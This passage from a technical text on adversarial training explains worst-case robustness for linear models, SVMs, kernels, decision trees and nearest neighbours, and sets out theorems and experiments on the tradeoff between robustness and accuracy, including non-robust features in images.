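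They also found that reweighting can be repaired by giving the adversary less freedom. The user sorts the data into groups, such as classes or the places where the data came from, and the adversary must give every example in a group the same weight. It can no longer pick out individual errors, so a classifier does well only if no group has an unusually high error rate. On Adult, a standard test dataset, with groups based on class, this lowered the worst-case error over group weights from 30.4% under ERM to 19.1%, but raised the ordinary error rate from 15.3% to 18.7%. The benefit depends on the user choosing groups whose proportions might actually change, just as the benefit of adversarial training depends on choosing changes that a model should ignore.

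## Exact results for linear models, kernels, trees and nearest neighbours

The worst-case objective is not specific to neural networks, and for several older kinds of model the inner maximum has a formula or a short exact procedure. A poor result with a neural network may come from the objective or from a search that missed the worst input, and computing the maximum exactly in these older models rules out the second cause. The simplest models also allow an exact comparison of random and worst-case augmentation.

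### Noise against an adversary in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number $y$ from an input $x$ with a weighted sum $w\cdot x$. The residual $r = y - w\cdot x$ is the error of the prediction, and the usual loss is $r^2$. Adding $\delta$ to the input changes the residual to $r - w\cdot\delta$.

Suppose the program adds independent Gaussian noise to each coordinate of the input, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected loss is

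$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-w\cdot\delta)^2\big]=r^2-2r\,\mathbb{E}[w\cdot\delta]+\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot\delta)^2\big]=r^2+\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2$$

The middle term vanishes because the noise averages to zero. Training on infinitely many noisy copies is therefore the same as training on the clean data with a penalty on the squared length of the weights. Statisticians call this ridge regression and use it to reduce overfitting, since large weights let a model react strongly to chance patterns in the training data.

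Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, proved a more general version. With plenty of data and a flexible model, adding a little noise to the inputs has the same effect as penalising the squared slope of the model's output with respect to its input. Bishop wrote about neural networks but remarked that the analysis was not specific to them. In a linear model the slope is $w$ everywhere, and the result holds for noise of any size.

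Now let an adversary choose any change with $\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon$. The product $w\cdot\delta$ can take any value from $-\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ to $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, with the extremes where $\delta$ is parallel to $w$. The adversary picks the end that makes the residual larger:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}(r-w\cdot\delta)^2=\big(|r|+\varepsilon\|w\|_2\big)^2=r^2+2\varepsilon|r|\,\|w\|_2+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$$

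The last term is the ridge penalty again, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $\sigma$. The middle term is new, and it appears because the adversary always enlarges a residual, whereas noise is equally likely to shrink it.

With $\|w\|_2=1$ and $\varepsilon=\sigma=0.1$, an example with a residual of 0.5 has a clean loss of 0.25, a noisy loss of 0.26 and a worst-case loss of 0.36. With a residual of 2, the three losses are 4, 4.01 and 4.41. Noise adds 0.01 in both cases, but the adversary adds 0.11 in the first and 0.41 in the second. The worst-case objective therefore adds most to the examples that the model fits worst, including any whose recorded answer is wrong.

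This comparison favours the noise, because noise of strength $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt d$, far more than $\sigma$ when $d$ is large. If the noise has the same typical length as the adversary's budget, then $\sigma^2=\varepsilon^2/d$ and the noise penalty is only $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2/d$. For an input with 10,000 coordinates, that is one ten-thousandth of the adversary's last term.

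### Linear classifiers and dual norms

A linear classifier predicts $+1$ or $-1$ from the sign of a score, $w\cdot x+b$. The margin $m=y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive when the prediction is correct, and the loss $\ell(m)$ falls as the margin grows. The adversary wants the smallest possible margin. The most that it can take away is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\|w\|_*$$

where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm, defined as the largest value of $w\cdot\delta$ over all changes of size at most 1. The dual norm depends on how the designer measures changes. For an $\ell_2$ budget it is the $\ell_2$ norm again. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, which limits every coordinate separately, it is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute weights. For an $\ell_1$ budget, which limits the total change, it is the largest single weight, because the adversary does best by spending everything on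 one coordinate.

The inner maximum is then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(m+y\,w\cdot\delta\big)=\ell\big(m-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)$$

Adversarial training of a linear classifier is ordinary training after subtracting the same amount from every margin. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a general form of this rule for regression and classification with convex losses. Training then requires no search for the worst-case perturbation, and the remaining problem is convex, so standard solvers can find its global minimum. Linear examples designed to show that robustness can reduce accuracy rely on the same formula.

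### Why random changes miss the worst case

Take a classifier with 10,000 weights of 0.01 each, and let every coordinate of the input change by up to 0.01. The worst change moves every coordinate in the harmful direction, so the effects add up:

$$10{,}000\times0.01\times0.01=1.0$$

Now change every coordinate by the same 0.01, but choose each direction by tossing a coin. Each coordinate adds or subtracts 0.0001, most of these effects cancel, and the shift in the score has a standard deviation of

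$$\sqrt{10{,}000}\times0.01\times0.01=0.01$$

The worst change moves the score $10{,}000/\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$ times as far as a typical random one. The same $\sqrt d$ ratio was 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

In general, the ratio is $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$, which reaches $\sqrt d$ only if all the weights have the same absolute value. If only one weight is nonzero, the ratio is 1, and choosing the sign of the change at random gives the worst case half the time.

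More random draws hardly help. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, the probability that one draw reaches even half of the worst shift is below $10^{-540}$. Suppose an example has margin $m = 0.5$ and the loss is logistic, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, so its clean loss is 0.474. Random changes leave the margin very close to 0.5 and raise the average loss by about 0.00001. The worst change moves the margin to $-0.5$, which flips the prediction and raises the loss to 0.974. Training on random copies therefore barely penalizes this weakness. For random changes to typically move the score by 1.0, they would have to be 100 times as strong, which would destroy an image with pixel values between 0 and 1.

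Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar result for distances. For linear classifiers, the distance an input must move in a random direction before the predicted label changes is about $\sqrt d$ times the distance to the nearest point where it changes, up to constant factors and with high probability. The weights need not be equal, because the direction is uniformly random. The result extends to nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between classes is nearly flat. For noise measured in other norms, *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) obtains the $\sqrt d$ factor for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, which are unlikely to include a single dominant one. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a linear example with 2,500 dimensions, where the classifier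 tolerates random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial change.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied a compromise between random and worst-case changes, in which the adversary finds the most damaging combination of $m$ randomly chosen directions. The necessary distance falls to about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the minimum. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, the adversary needs a change about ten times the minimum, which may still be too small to see in an image. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, searching over combinations of 100 random directions therefore cuts the factor from 100 to 10, which is far more than many separate random draws would achieve.

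Random augmentation can still be useful, because the argument above concerns changes with thousands of free coordinates. A rotation has only one, its angle, so a few dozen random draws cover the allowed range well and may come close to the worst angle. Random and worst-case augmentation differ most when the perturbation set has many dimensions and the model's decision depends on many of them.

### Support vector machines and the shared budget

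A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that uses the hinge loss, $\max(1-m,0)$, and a penalty on the size of the weights. The hinge loss is zero once the margin reaches 1. If the adversary has a separate budget $\varepsilon$ for every example, as in ordinary adversarial training, the formula for linear classifiers gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(1-m_i+\varepsilon\|w\|_*,\,0\big)$$

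The weights appear inside the hinge here, so this is not the standard SVM, where the penalty stands outside. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, found the adversary that does correspond to the standard form. It has one budget $c$ for the whole training set and can divide it among the examples however it likes:

$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{hinge}_i(\delta_i)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(1-m_i,0)+c\,\|w\|_*$$

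The theorem holds because moving one example by a distance $t$ lowers its margin by at most $t\|w\|_*$, and the hinge loss rises no faster than the margin falls. Moves with a total length of $c$ therefore add at most $c\|w\|_*$ to the loss. The adversary can reach this bound by moving a single misclassified example the full distance $c$, since the hinge loss of such an example rises exactly as fast as its margin falls. A misclassified example always exists because the theorem assumes that no linear classifier can separate the classes.

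Suppose three examples have margins of 2, 1.2 and $-0.3$, with $\|w\|_*=1$ and a budget of 0.5. The clean hinge losses are 0, 0 and 1.3. An adversary with a shared budget moves only the third example and raises the total loss from 1.3 to 1.8. An adversary with a budget of 0.5 for each example lowers all three margins, which gives losses of 0, 0.3 and 1.8 and a total of 2.1. If all three margins were 2, neither adversary could add any loss, but the SVM penalty would still be 0.5, so for separable data the penalty is only an upper bound on the loss that the shared-budget adversary can add.

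Xu and colleagues considered separate budgets too cautious because the adversary can make the worst move on every example at once. To cover every move the shared budget allows, separate budgets would have to allow $n$ times as much total movement. Xu and colleagues also cited 2007 experiments by Trafalis and Gilbert, in which an ordinary regularised classifier often beat one trained with separate budgets when the disturbances were more like noise than deliberate attacks. The standard SVM is a worst-case method, but its adversary resembles the kind in distributionally robust optimisation that limits average movement. The SVM does not guarantee that each input can withstand a change of a fixed size.

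They also argued that robustness explains why regularised SVMs work on new data. Their proof treats the test set as a disturbed copy of the training set. It pairs test examples with training examples that have the same label and lie within a distance $c$. As both sets grow, the share of examples that can be paired approaches 100%, and the robust objective bounds the loss on those examples. This gives a reason to expect worst-case training to help on ordinary inputs. But the proof divides the input space into small cells and needs enough data to fill them, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. For inputs such as images, no realistic training set would be large enough to make the bound informative.

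In this theory, a penalty on $\|w\|_2$ assumes disturbances that are equally large in all directions. If they are not, the designer should choose a different norm. Xu and colleagues suggest splitting the training data into halves, treating one as a disturbed copy of the other, and choosing the norm to suit the differences between them.

### Linear regression, lasso and ridge

For regression with a separate budget for each example, Ribeiro and colleagues start from the objective

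$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2$$

and ask when its solution matches that of a familiar method. Ridge regression adds a multiple of $\|w\|_2^2$ to the average squared error. The lasso adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$, which pushes many weights to exactly zero and so selects a few useful inputs. Since the $\ell_1$ norm is dual to the $\ell_\infty$ norm, adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget should behave like the lasso, and training with an $\ell_2$ budget like ridge regression.

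Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the solutions match under certain conditions. Suppose all the answers $y_i$ are positive, each input variable averages zero over the data, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its answer in size. Every residual is then positive, and the average residual equals the average answer, $\bar y$, whatever the weights are. The objective becomes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i^2+\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_*+\bar y\big)^2-\bar y^2$$

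which is the squared error plus a penalty that rises with the dual norm. Its solution is also a lasso solution, for some strength of the lasso penalty, if the budget is $\ell_\infty$, and a ridge solution if it is $\ell_2$. The match is approximate for a wider class of data with symmetrically distributed inputs. On a medical dataset with ten measurements from each of 442 diabetes patients, the weights from $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training and from the lasso were almost indistinguishable over a range of penalty strengths.

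#### A sudden switch to fitting everything

Adversarial training differs from ridge regression and the lasso when the model has more weights than training examples. Many choices of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and the one with the smallest norm is called the minimum-norm interpolator. Ridge regression and the lasso approach it only as their penalties shrink to zero, but Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training gives exactly this solution for every budget up to a positive threshold. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) reported this effect earlier.

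One training example shows why. Let $x$ have length 1 and let $y=1$, so that the best weights are $w=\alpha x$ for some $\alpha$. The adversarial loss is the square of $|1-\alpha|+\varepsilon|\alpha|$. For any $\varepsilon$ below 1, the first term falls faster than the second rises as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, so the minimum is at $\alpha=1$, a perfect fit. For any $\varepsilon$ above 1, the minimum is at $\alpha=0$ and the model ignores the input. Ridge regression with penalty strength $\lambda$ gives $\alpha=1/(1+\lambda)$, which declines smoothly as $\lambda$ grows.

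With a small budget, adversarial training therefore still lets a large linear model fit all the noise in its training data, and only selects the smallest weights that do so. In experiments on 60 synthetic training examples, Ribeiro and colleagues found the jump at the predicted threshold, and the threshold rose as they added input variables. On wheat data with 1,000 genetic variables, the lasso and $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training, each at its best setting, clearly beat the minimum-norm interpolator. With many more variables, the three performed about equally well.

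Extra variables do not always help robustness. If training favours weights with a small $\ell_2$ norm but the attack has an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the bound on the damage grows with the square root of the number of variables $d$, for the same reason that the worst change has $\sqrt d$ times the effect of a random one. Ribeiro and colleagues also found that training with the same budget as the attack did not always give the lowest error under that attack.

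#### A penalty that adjusts to the noise

The right strength for the lasso penalty depends on how noisy the answers are, which the user rarely knows. Worst-case training has an advantage here, because the cross term $2\varepsilon|r_i|\,\|w\|_*$ in the adversarial objective grows with the residuals, so noisier data produce a stronger penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues prove an error bound similar to the lasso's for a budget chosen without knowing the noise level. In the wheat experiment, a budget set by this theory did about as well as a lasso whose penalty they had tuned by repeated testing on held-out data. A variant called the square-root lasso also doesn't require knowing the noise level.

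Under this theory, for low error on ordinary inputs, the budget $\varepsilon$ should shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. For protection against a fixed attack, it should stay near the size of the attack regardless of $n$. Preventing overfitting and defining robustness are therefore compatible uses of $\varepsilon$ for small datasets, but they require different budgets for large ones, where a fixed budget continues to distort the solution after overfitting has stopped being a problem.

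These results describe the exact minimum of the objective, but most training programs approach it in small noisy steps. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ_2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analysed stochastic gradient descent on this regression problem with Gaussian inputs. Up to constant factors, the adversarial risk evolves as it would in least squares with a learning rate and a ridge penalty that adjust during training. If training converges, it reaches the solution of a ridge regression. Unlike in ordinary least squares, no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best robust weights, even when the answers contain no noise.

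### Kernels: changing the features or the input

A kernel method fits a linear model to transformed inputs. It replaces $x$ with a list of features $\phi(x)$, which may be infinitely long, and predicts with $f(x)=\langle f,\phi(x)\rangle$. It never computes the features explicitly, because it uses only the kernel $k(x,x')=\langle\phi(x),\phi(x')\rangle$, which measures the similarity of two inputs. The prediction is linear in the features but can be nonlinear in $x$, so the difficulty of the inner maximum depends on whether the adversary may alter the features or the input.

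#### Perturbing the features

If the adversary alters the features, the formula from linear regression carries over. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, show that

$$\max_{\|d\|_{\mathcal H}\le\varepsilon}\big(y-\langle f,\phi(x)+d\rangle\big)^2=\big(|y-f(x)|+\varepsilon\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\big)^2$$

where $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$ is the length of $f$ in feature space. They minimise the average of this loss by solving a series of weighted kernel ridge regressions, usually only a few. Xu and colleagues had earlier shown that the kernel SVM corresponds to a shared budget in feature space. With the popular Gaussian kernel, however, the training data are always separable, so there the SVM penalty is only an upper bound.

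Although attackers change inputs rather than the infinite list of features, the result still applies to their attacks because a small change to an input moves its features only a little. With the Gaussian kernel $k(x,x')=\exp(-\|x-x'\|_2^2)$, the squared distance between the features of two inputs is $2-2k(x,x')$, so a feature budget of 0.1 covers every input change of length up to about 0.07. The budget also covers many points in feature space that correspond to no input, so the feature-space loss is an upper bound on the input-space loss and may be a loose one.

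Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on Abalone, a standard dataset for predicting the age of shellfish. The scores below are $R^2$, the share of the variation that the model explains. A negative score means the model does worse than always predicting the average.

| Training method | No attack | $\ell_2$ attack of 0.1 | $\ell_\infty$ attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
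| Feature changes, budget shrinking with $1/\sqrt n$ | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature changes, budget 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature changes, budget 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input changes, $\ell_2$ budget | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input changes, $\ell_\infty$ budget | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

A shrinking budget did not lower the clean score and still improved the results under attack. The larger fixed budget of 0.1 gave the best score under the strongest attack but lowered the clean score by a third. Training on input changes barely improved on ridge regression, even against attacks of the same type. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. If so, the results in the last two rows are due more to an approximate search than to the input-space objective.

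#### Perturbing the input

When the adversary changes the input, the inner problem is no longer concave. It may have many local peaks, as with a neural network, and no formula gives the highest one. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, replace it with an approximation for small budgets. Over a short distance the model is nearly linear, so the most that an adversary can change the output is about $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of its slope. For binary classification with an $\ell_\infty$ budget they solve

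$$\min_f\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i\big(f(x_i)\big)+\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|f\|_{\mathcal H}^2$$

This problem is convex, but their version for more than two classes is not, and they solve it approximately. The slope penalty is the worst-case counterpart of Bishop's result that training with small random noise adds a penalty on the squared slope, in proportion to $\sigma^2$. Training against an adversary adds a penalty on the slope itself, in proportion to $\varepsilon$, which is much larger than $\varepsilon^2$ when the budget is small.

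Yadav and colleagues mainly asked whether some kinds of model are harder to attack even without adversarial training. On three datasets of small greyscale images, kernel classifiers lost accuracy more slowly than ordinarily trained neural networks as the attack budget grew, with a gap of up to 40 percentage points. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, kernel logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel had 73.4% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 40 on the 0 to 255 scale, while a small convolutional network had 28.0% even with adversarial training. Applying their approximate method to the kernel classifier made it even more robust.

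These figures need some caution. Kernel logistic regression had lower clean accuracy than almost every other model, and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, the adversarially trained version had the lowest of all. A budget of 40 is also five times the 8 that Yadav and colleagues used for adversarial training on FashionMNIST. The choice of loss mattered a great deal, since kernel ridge regression with the same Gaussian kernel kept only 12.5% on KMNIST. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks, which other researchers had tuned for neural networks, may overstate the robustness of kernels. They checked with a gradient-free attack and found a serious overestimate for only one family, a random approximation to the Laplacian kernel. On the colour images of CIFAR-10, kernels beat fully connected networks by at most about 4 points in pairwise tests, and the convolutional network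 was at least as robust as the kernels.

### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold. Gradient attacks do not work on it because it has no useful gradient. For a single tree and an $\ell_\infty$ budget, however, the inner maximum is easy to compute exactly. An algorithm follows the input down the tree and takes both branches whenever a change of at most $\varepsilon$ could push the feature across the threshold, keeping track of the range of values each feature can still take. If any leaf it reaches has the wrong label, an adversary can cause a misclassification within the budget.

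Training is harder, since the tree's splits determine which examples the adversary can move. The standard method builds a tree one split at a time, picking the split with the best score. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) pick the split with the best worst-case score instead. Only examples within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold can switch sides, but the adversary decides separately for each, so $k$ such examples give $2^k$ combinations. An exact search takes exponential time, so they use a fast approximation.

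Their illustration has ten points and two features. Splitting on the second feature classifies 80% of the points correctly, but every point lies so close to the threshold that an adversary can reduce the accuracy to zero. Splitting on the first feature classifies 70% correctly, and no allowed perturbation changes any prediction. Ordinary training splits on the second feature and robust training splits on the first, which lowers clean accuracy from 80% to 70%. The second feature is non-robust, meaning that it usually predicts the label but a small change can reverse it.

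In practice engineers combine hundreds of trees, and the adversary must then find one change that works against their combined vote. Integer programming can do this search exactly, but it is very slow for large ensembles. In tests on MNIST and FashionMNIST with 200 trees, Chen and colleagues found that ordinary ensembles failed under changes that looked like faint noise, while robust ones failed only under much larger, clearly visible changes. They also described an earlier attempt to train tree ensembles on adversarial examples in which only a few features were altered. This improved robustness to that kind of change but made the ensembles noticeably less robust to changes measured in the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms.

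For a single tree of limited depth, the whole problem can be solved exactly. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) combines the inner and outer problems into one minimisation that standard solvers can handle. The optimal trees were only slightly better than those from existing fast methods, which suggests that building robust trees one question at a time loses little. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) compared robust tree ensembles and found that the methods with the best results for their training time typically produced ensembles that took a long time to verify.

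### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. It has no weights to train, so the inner question becomes whether a change of at most $\varepsilon$ can bring the input closer to an example with a different label. Moving an input by a distance $t$ changes its distance to any training example by at most $t$. The prediction is therefore safe if

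$$2\|\delta\|<d_{\text{other}}-d_{\text{same}}$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the distance to the nearest example with the predicted label and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distance to the nearest example with any other. If these are 3 and 5, no change shorter than 1 can alter the prediction. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) proves a version for distance measures that are themselves learned from data, with an extra factor for how fast the learned distance can change. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For Euclidean distance an exact answer is also possible, by solving one convex problem for each training example with another label, though this is slow for large datasets.

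More data can make a nearest-neighbour classifier less robust. Suppose that 10% of the people with a certain set of symptoms have a different illness from the rest. In a large enough dataset, every patient with those symptoms will have a near neighbour from the minority, so a tiny change to the patient's data is enough to produce the minority's diagnosis. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) proves that wherever labels are uncertain in this way, robustness falls to zero as the data grow, even if the classifier takes a vote among $k$ neighbours, for any fixed $k$. With $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, robustness approaches that of the best possible classifier if $k$ grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{dn\log n}$. For 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, that is about 3,000 neighbours, which is too many to be practical.

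The paper instead proposes editing the training set and using a single neighbour. In its experiments, this did as well as or better than both the standard method and nearest neighbours with adversarial training. A later technique, adversarial pruning, deletes training examples until the remaining examples of different classes are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) report in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* that other researchers have proved that nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers can approach the best possible robust accuracy after such pruning. Pruning fits awkwardly with the idea of adversarial training as extra data, because it achieves robustness by removing examples.

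Pruning would remove very little from common image datasets. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.21 on a 0 to 1 scale, about seven times the usual limit on an attack's changes, 0.031. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it was 0.094 after they set aside three duplicate or very noisy images. They also prove that if whole classes are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, a classifier that picks the closest class is perfectly accurate and withstands every change up to $\varepsilon$. But "closest" in the theorem takes into account every image that could belong to a class, including those outside the training set. With a finite training set, a new photograph of a cat may be closer to a training photograph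 of a dog than to any of the training photographs of cats, so wide gaps between classes do not guarantee that nearest neighbours will be accurate.

Tests on digits are encouraging but hard to interpret. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared nearest neighbours with an adversarially trained network on MNIST. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, nearest neighbours kept 78% accuracy on altered digits that reduced the network's accuracy to zero. But an adversary with that budget could turn every pixel the same shade of grey, leaving no digit to classify. The 78% therefore mainly shows that this attack worked poorly against nearest neighbours. An attack designed for nearest neighbours produced images that began to look like digits of the wrong class, so people would notice part of the change too.

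Zhang and colleagues analyse how much smoothing is needed in a related classifier, which divides the input space into cells and fits a simple curve to the labels in each. Its worst-case error, beyond the error that no classifier can avoid on clean inputs, comes from its ordinary excess error and from the probability that an input lies within the attack radius of a boundary between predicted labels. Larger cells give fewer and smoother boundaries but blur real detail. Suppose there are $n$ examples of $d$ variables, and the probability of each label changes at a limited rate across the input space. Up to constants, the best cell width is then the larger of $n^{-1/(2+d)}$, which is the best width for ordinary accuracy, and the square root of the attack radius. For a radius of 0.01, the square root is 0.1. With 10,000 examples of a single variable, the best width for ordinary accuracy is about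 0.05, so robustness requires cells about twice as wide. With ten variables, the best width for ordinary accuracy is already about 0.46, so robustness requires no extra smoothing.

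## Theorems with unlimited data: when robustness must cost accuracy

With unlimited data and no restriction on the model, minimising clean error yields the Bayes classifier, which predicts the more probable label for every input. No classifier has lower clean error, so adversarial training can at best match it. Augmentation, whether random or worst-case, can therefore improve clean accuracy only when the data, the model or its training is limited. Theorems about unlimited data can still establish whether adversarial training matches the clean accuracy of ordinary training or does worse.

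### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution on which it falls behind. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One feature is usually right, and $d$ others each carry a very faint signal:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

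Given the label $y$, the weak features are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

Let $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$. Its sign is wrong only when the average falls more than three standard deviations from its mean in the direction of the wrong label. Predicting the label from this sign is therefore about 99.9% accurate.

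Now suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon=0.06$. Subtracting $0.06y$ from each weak feature moves the mean of their average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
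| Bayes classifier, using all features | 99.95% | 0.6% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

### A limit on every classifier

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier avoids this conflict. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then its robust accuracy against an $\ell_\infty$ adversary with $\varepsilon\ge2\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p=0.95$ the limit on robust accuracy is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves. The theorem covers every possible classifier, including neural networks of any size.

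The proof compares two groups of inputs. In 5% of clean inputs, the strong feature is wrong, so it indicates one class while the weak features indicate the other. The attack creates the same disagreement in the 95% of inputs where the strong feature is right, by making their weak features follow the other class's distribution. The two groups are then indistinguishable, but the correct answer matches the weak features in the first group and the strong feature in the second. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of the first group, so it follows the strong feature on at most a fifth of inputs with this disagreement. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the attacked 95%, or 19% of all inputs. Making its clean errors on other inputs would gain it less robust accuracy.

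The conflict arises only when the budget is large compared with the signal in each weak feature. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ in the same example, the attacked average still has a mean of 0.02 in the right direction, two standard deviations from zero. Averaging is then 97.7% accurate under attack, which is better than the strong feature.

A second theorem describes the classifier that training finds, assuming a linear support vector machine with a weight vector of length 1, $p\le0.975$ and $\eta\ge4/\sqrt d$ (0.04 for 10,000 features). Minimising the expected ordinary loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy at $\varepsilon\ge2\eta$. Minimising the expected worst-case loss gives zero weight to every weak feature, so clean and robust accuracy are both $p$. The formula for linear classifiers explains the difference. A weak feature with weight $w$ adds $\eta w$ to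 the average margin, but the adversary can subtract $\varepsilon w$, so at $\varepsilon=2\eta$ the feature lowers the average worst-case margin.

Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave some weight to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. They then used ordinary training on only the pixels most correlated with the label. With few pixels, this classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

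### Why the augmentation argument fails here

A good model for this distribution should not ignore every allowed change, although the case for adversarial training as the "ultimate" augmentation assumes that it should. For example, if an input has label $+1$, a strong feature of $+1$ and a weak average of 0.03, the attack moves the average to $-0.03$. Among clean inputs that look like the altered one, only about 3 in 10 million have the label $+1$, but adversarial training still labels the altered input $+1$. This is the same mistake as rotating a 6 into a 9 and keeping the label, although here each weak feature moved by only 0.06 of a standard deviation.

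To be invariant to such changes, a model must discard the weak features, which hold the information that raises accuracy from 95% to 99.95%. Random augmentation with the same budget barely reduces accuracy. Adding or subtracting 0.06 at random shifts the average of the weak features by only about 0.0006, so averaging them stays about 99.9% accurate. Adversarial training loses the information because the adversary selects the most confusing variant, and this selection was supposed to make it more helpful than ordinary augmentation.

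More data cannot fix this, because even the Bayes classifier fails under attack. Tsipras and colleagues offered the theorem as a possible explanation for their finding that adversarial training improved clean accuracy only when training sets were small.

### Non-robust features in photographs

The theorem proves that a conflict is possible, but it uses an artificial distribution. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), from the same research group, looked for similar features in real images.

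They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0$$

and robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. In the example above, the strong feature's correlation with the label is 0.90 and falls to 0.84 under attack. The scaled average of the weak features has a higher correlation, 0.95, but the attack changes it to $-0.95$.

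#### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features alone can teach a model to classify ordinary images:

1. They trained a classifier in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image they chose a target class, and added a small perturbation that made this classifier predict the target.
3. They replaced the image's label with the target class. To a person, the new dataset looks completely mislabelled, with a photograph of a dog labelled "cat", for example.
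4. They trained a new classifier on these images in the ordinary way, and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels.

They chose target labels in two ways. In one version the target was random, so the visible content of an image had almost no relation to its new label. In the other, the original class determined the target, so all dogs might be labeled "cat". The second version is a harder test, because a model that learns from the visible content will give wrong answers.

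| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, targets set by original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

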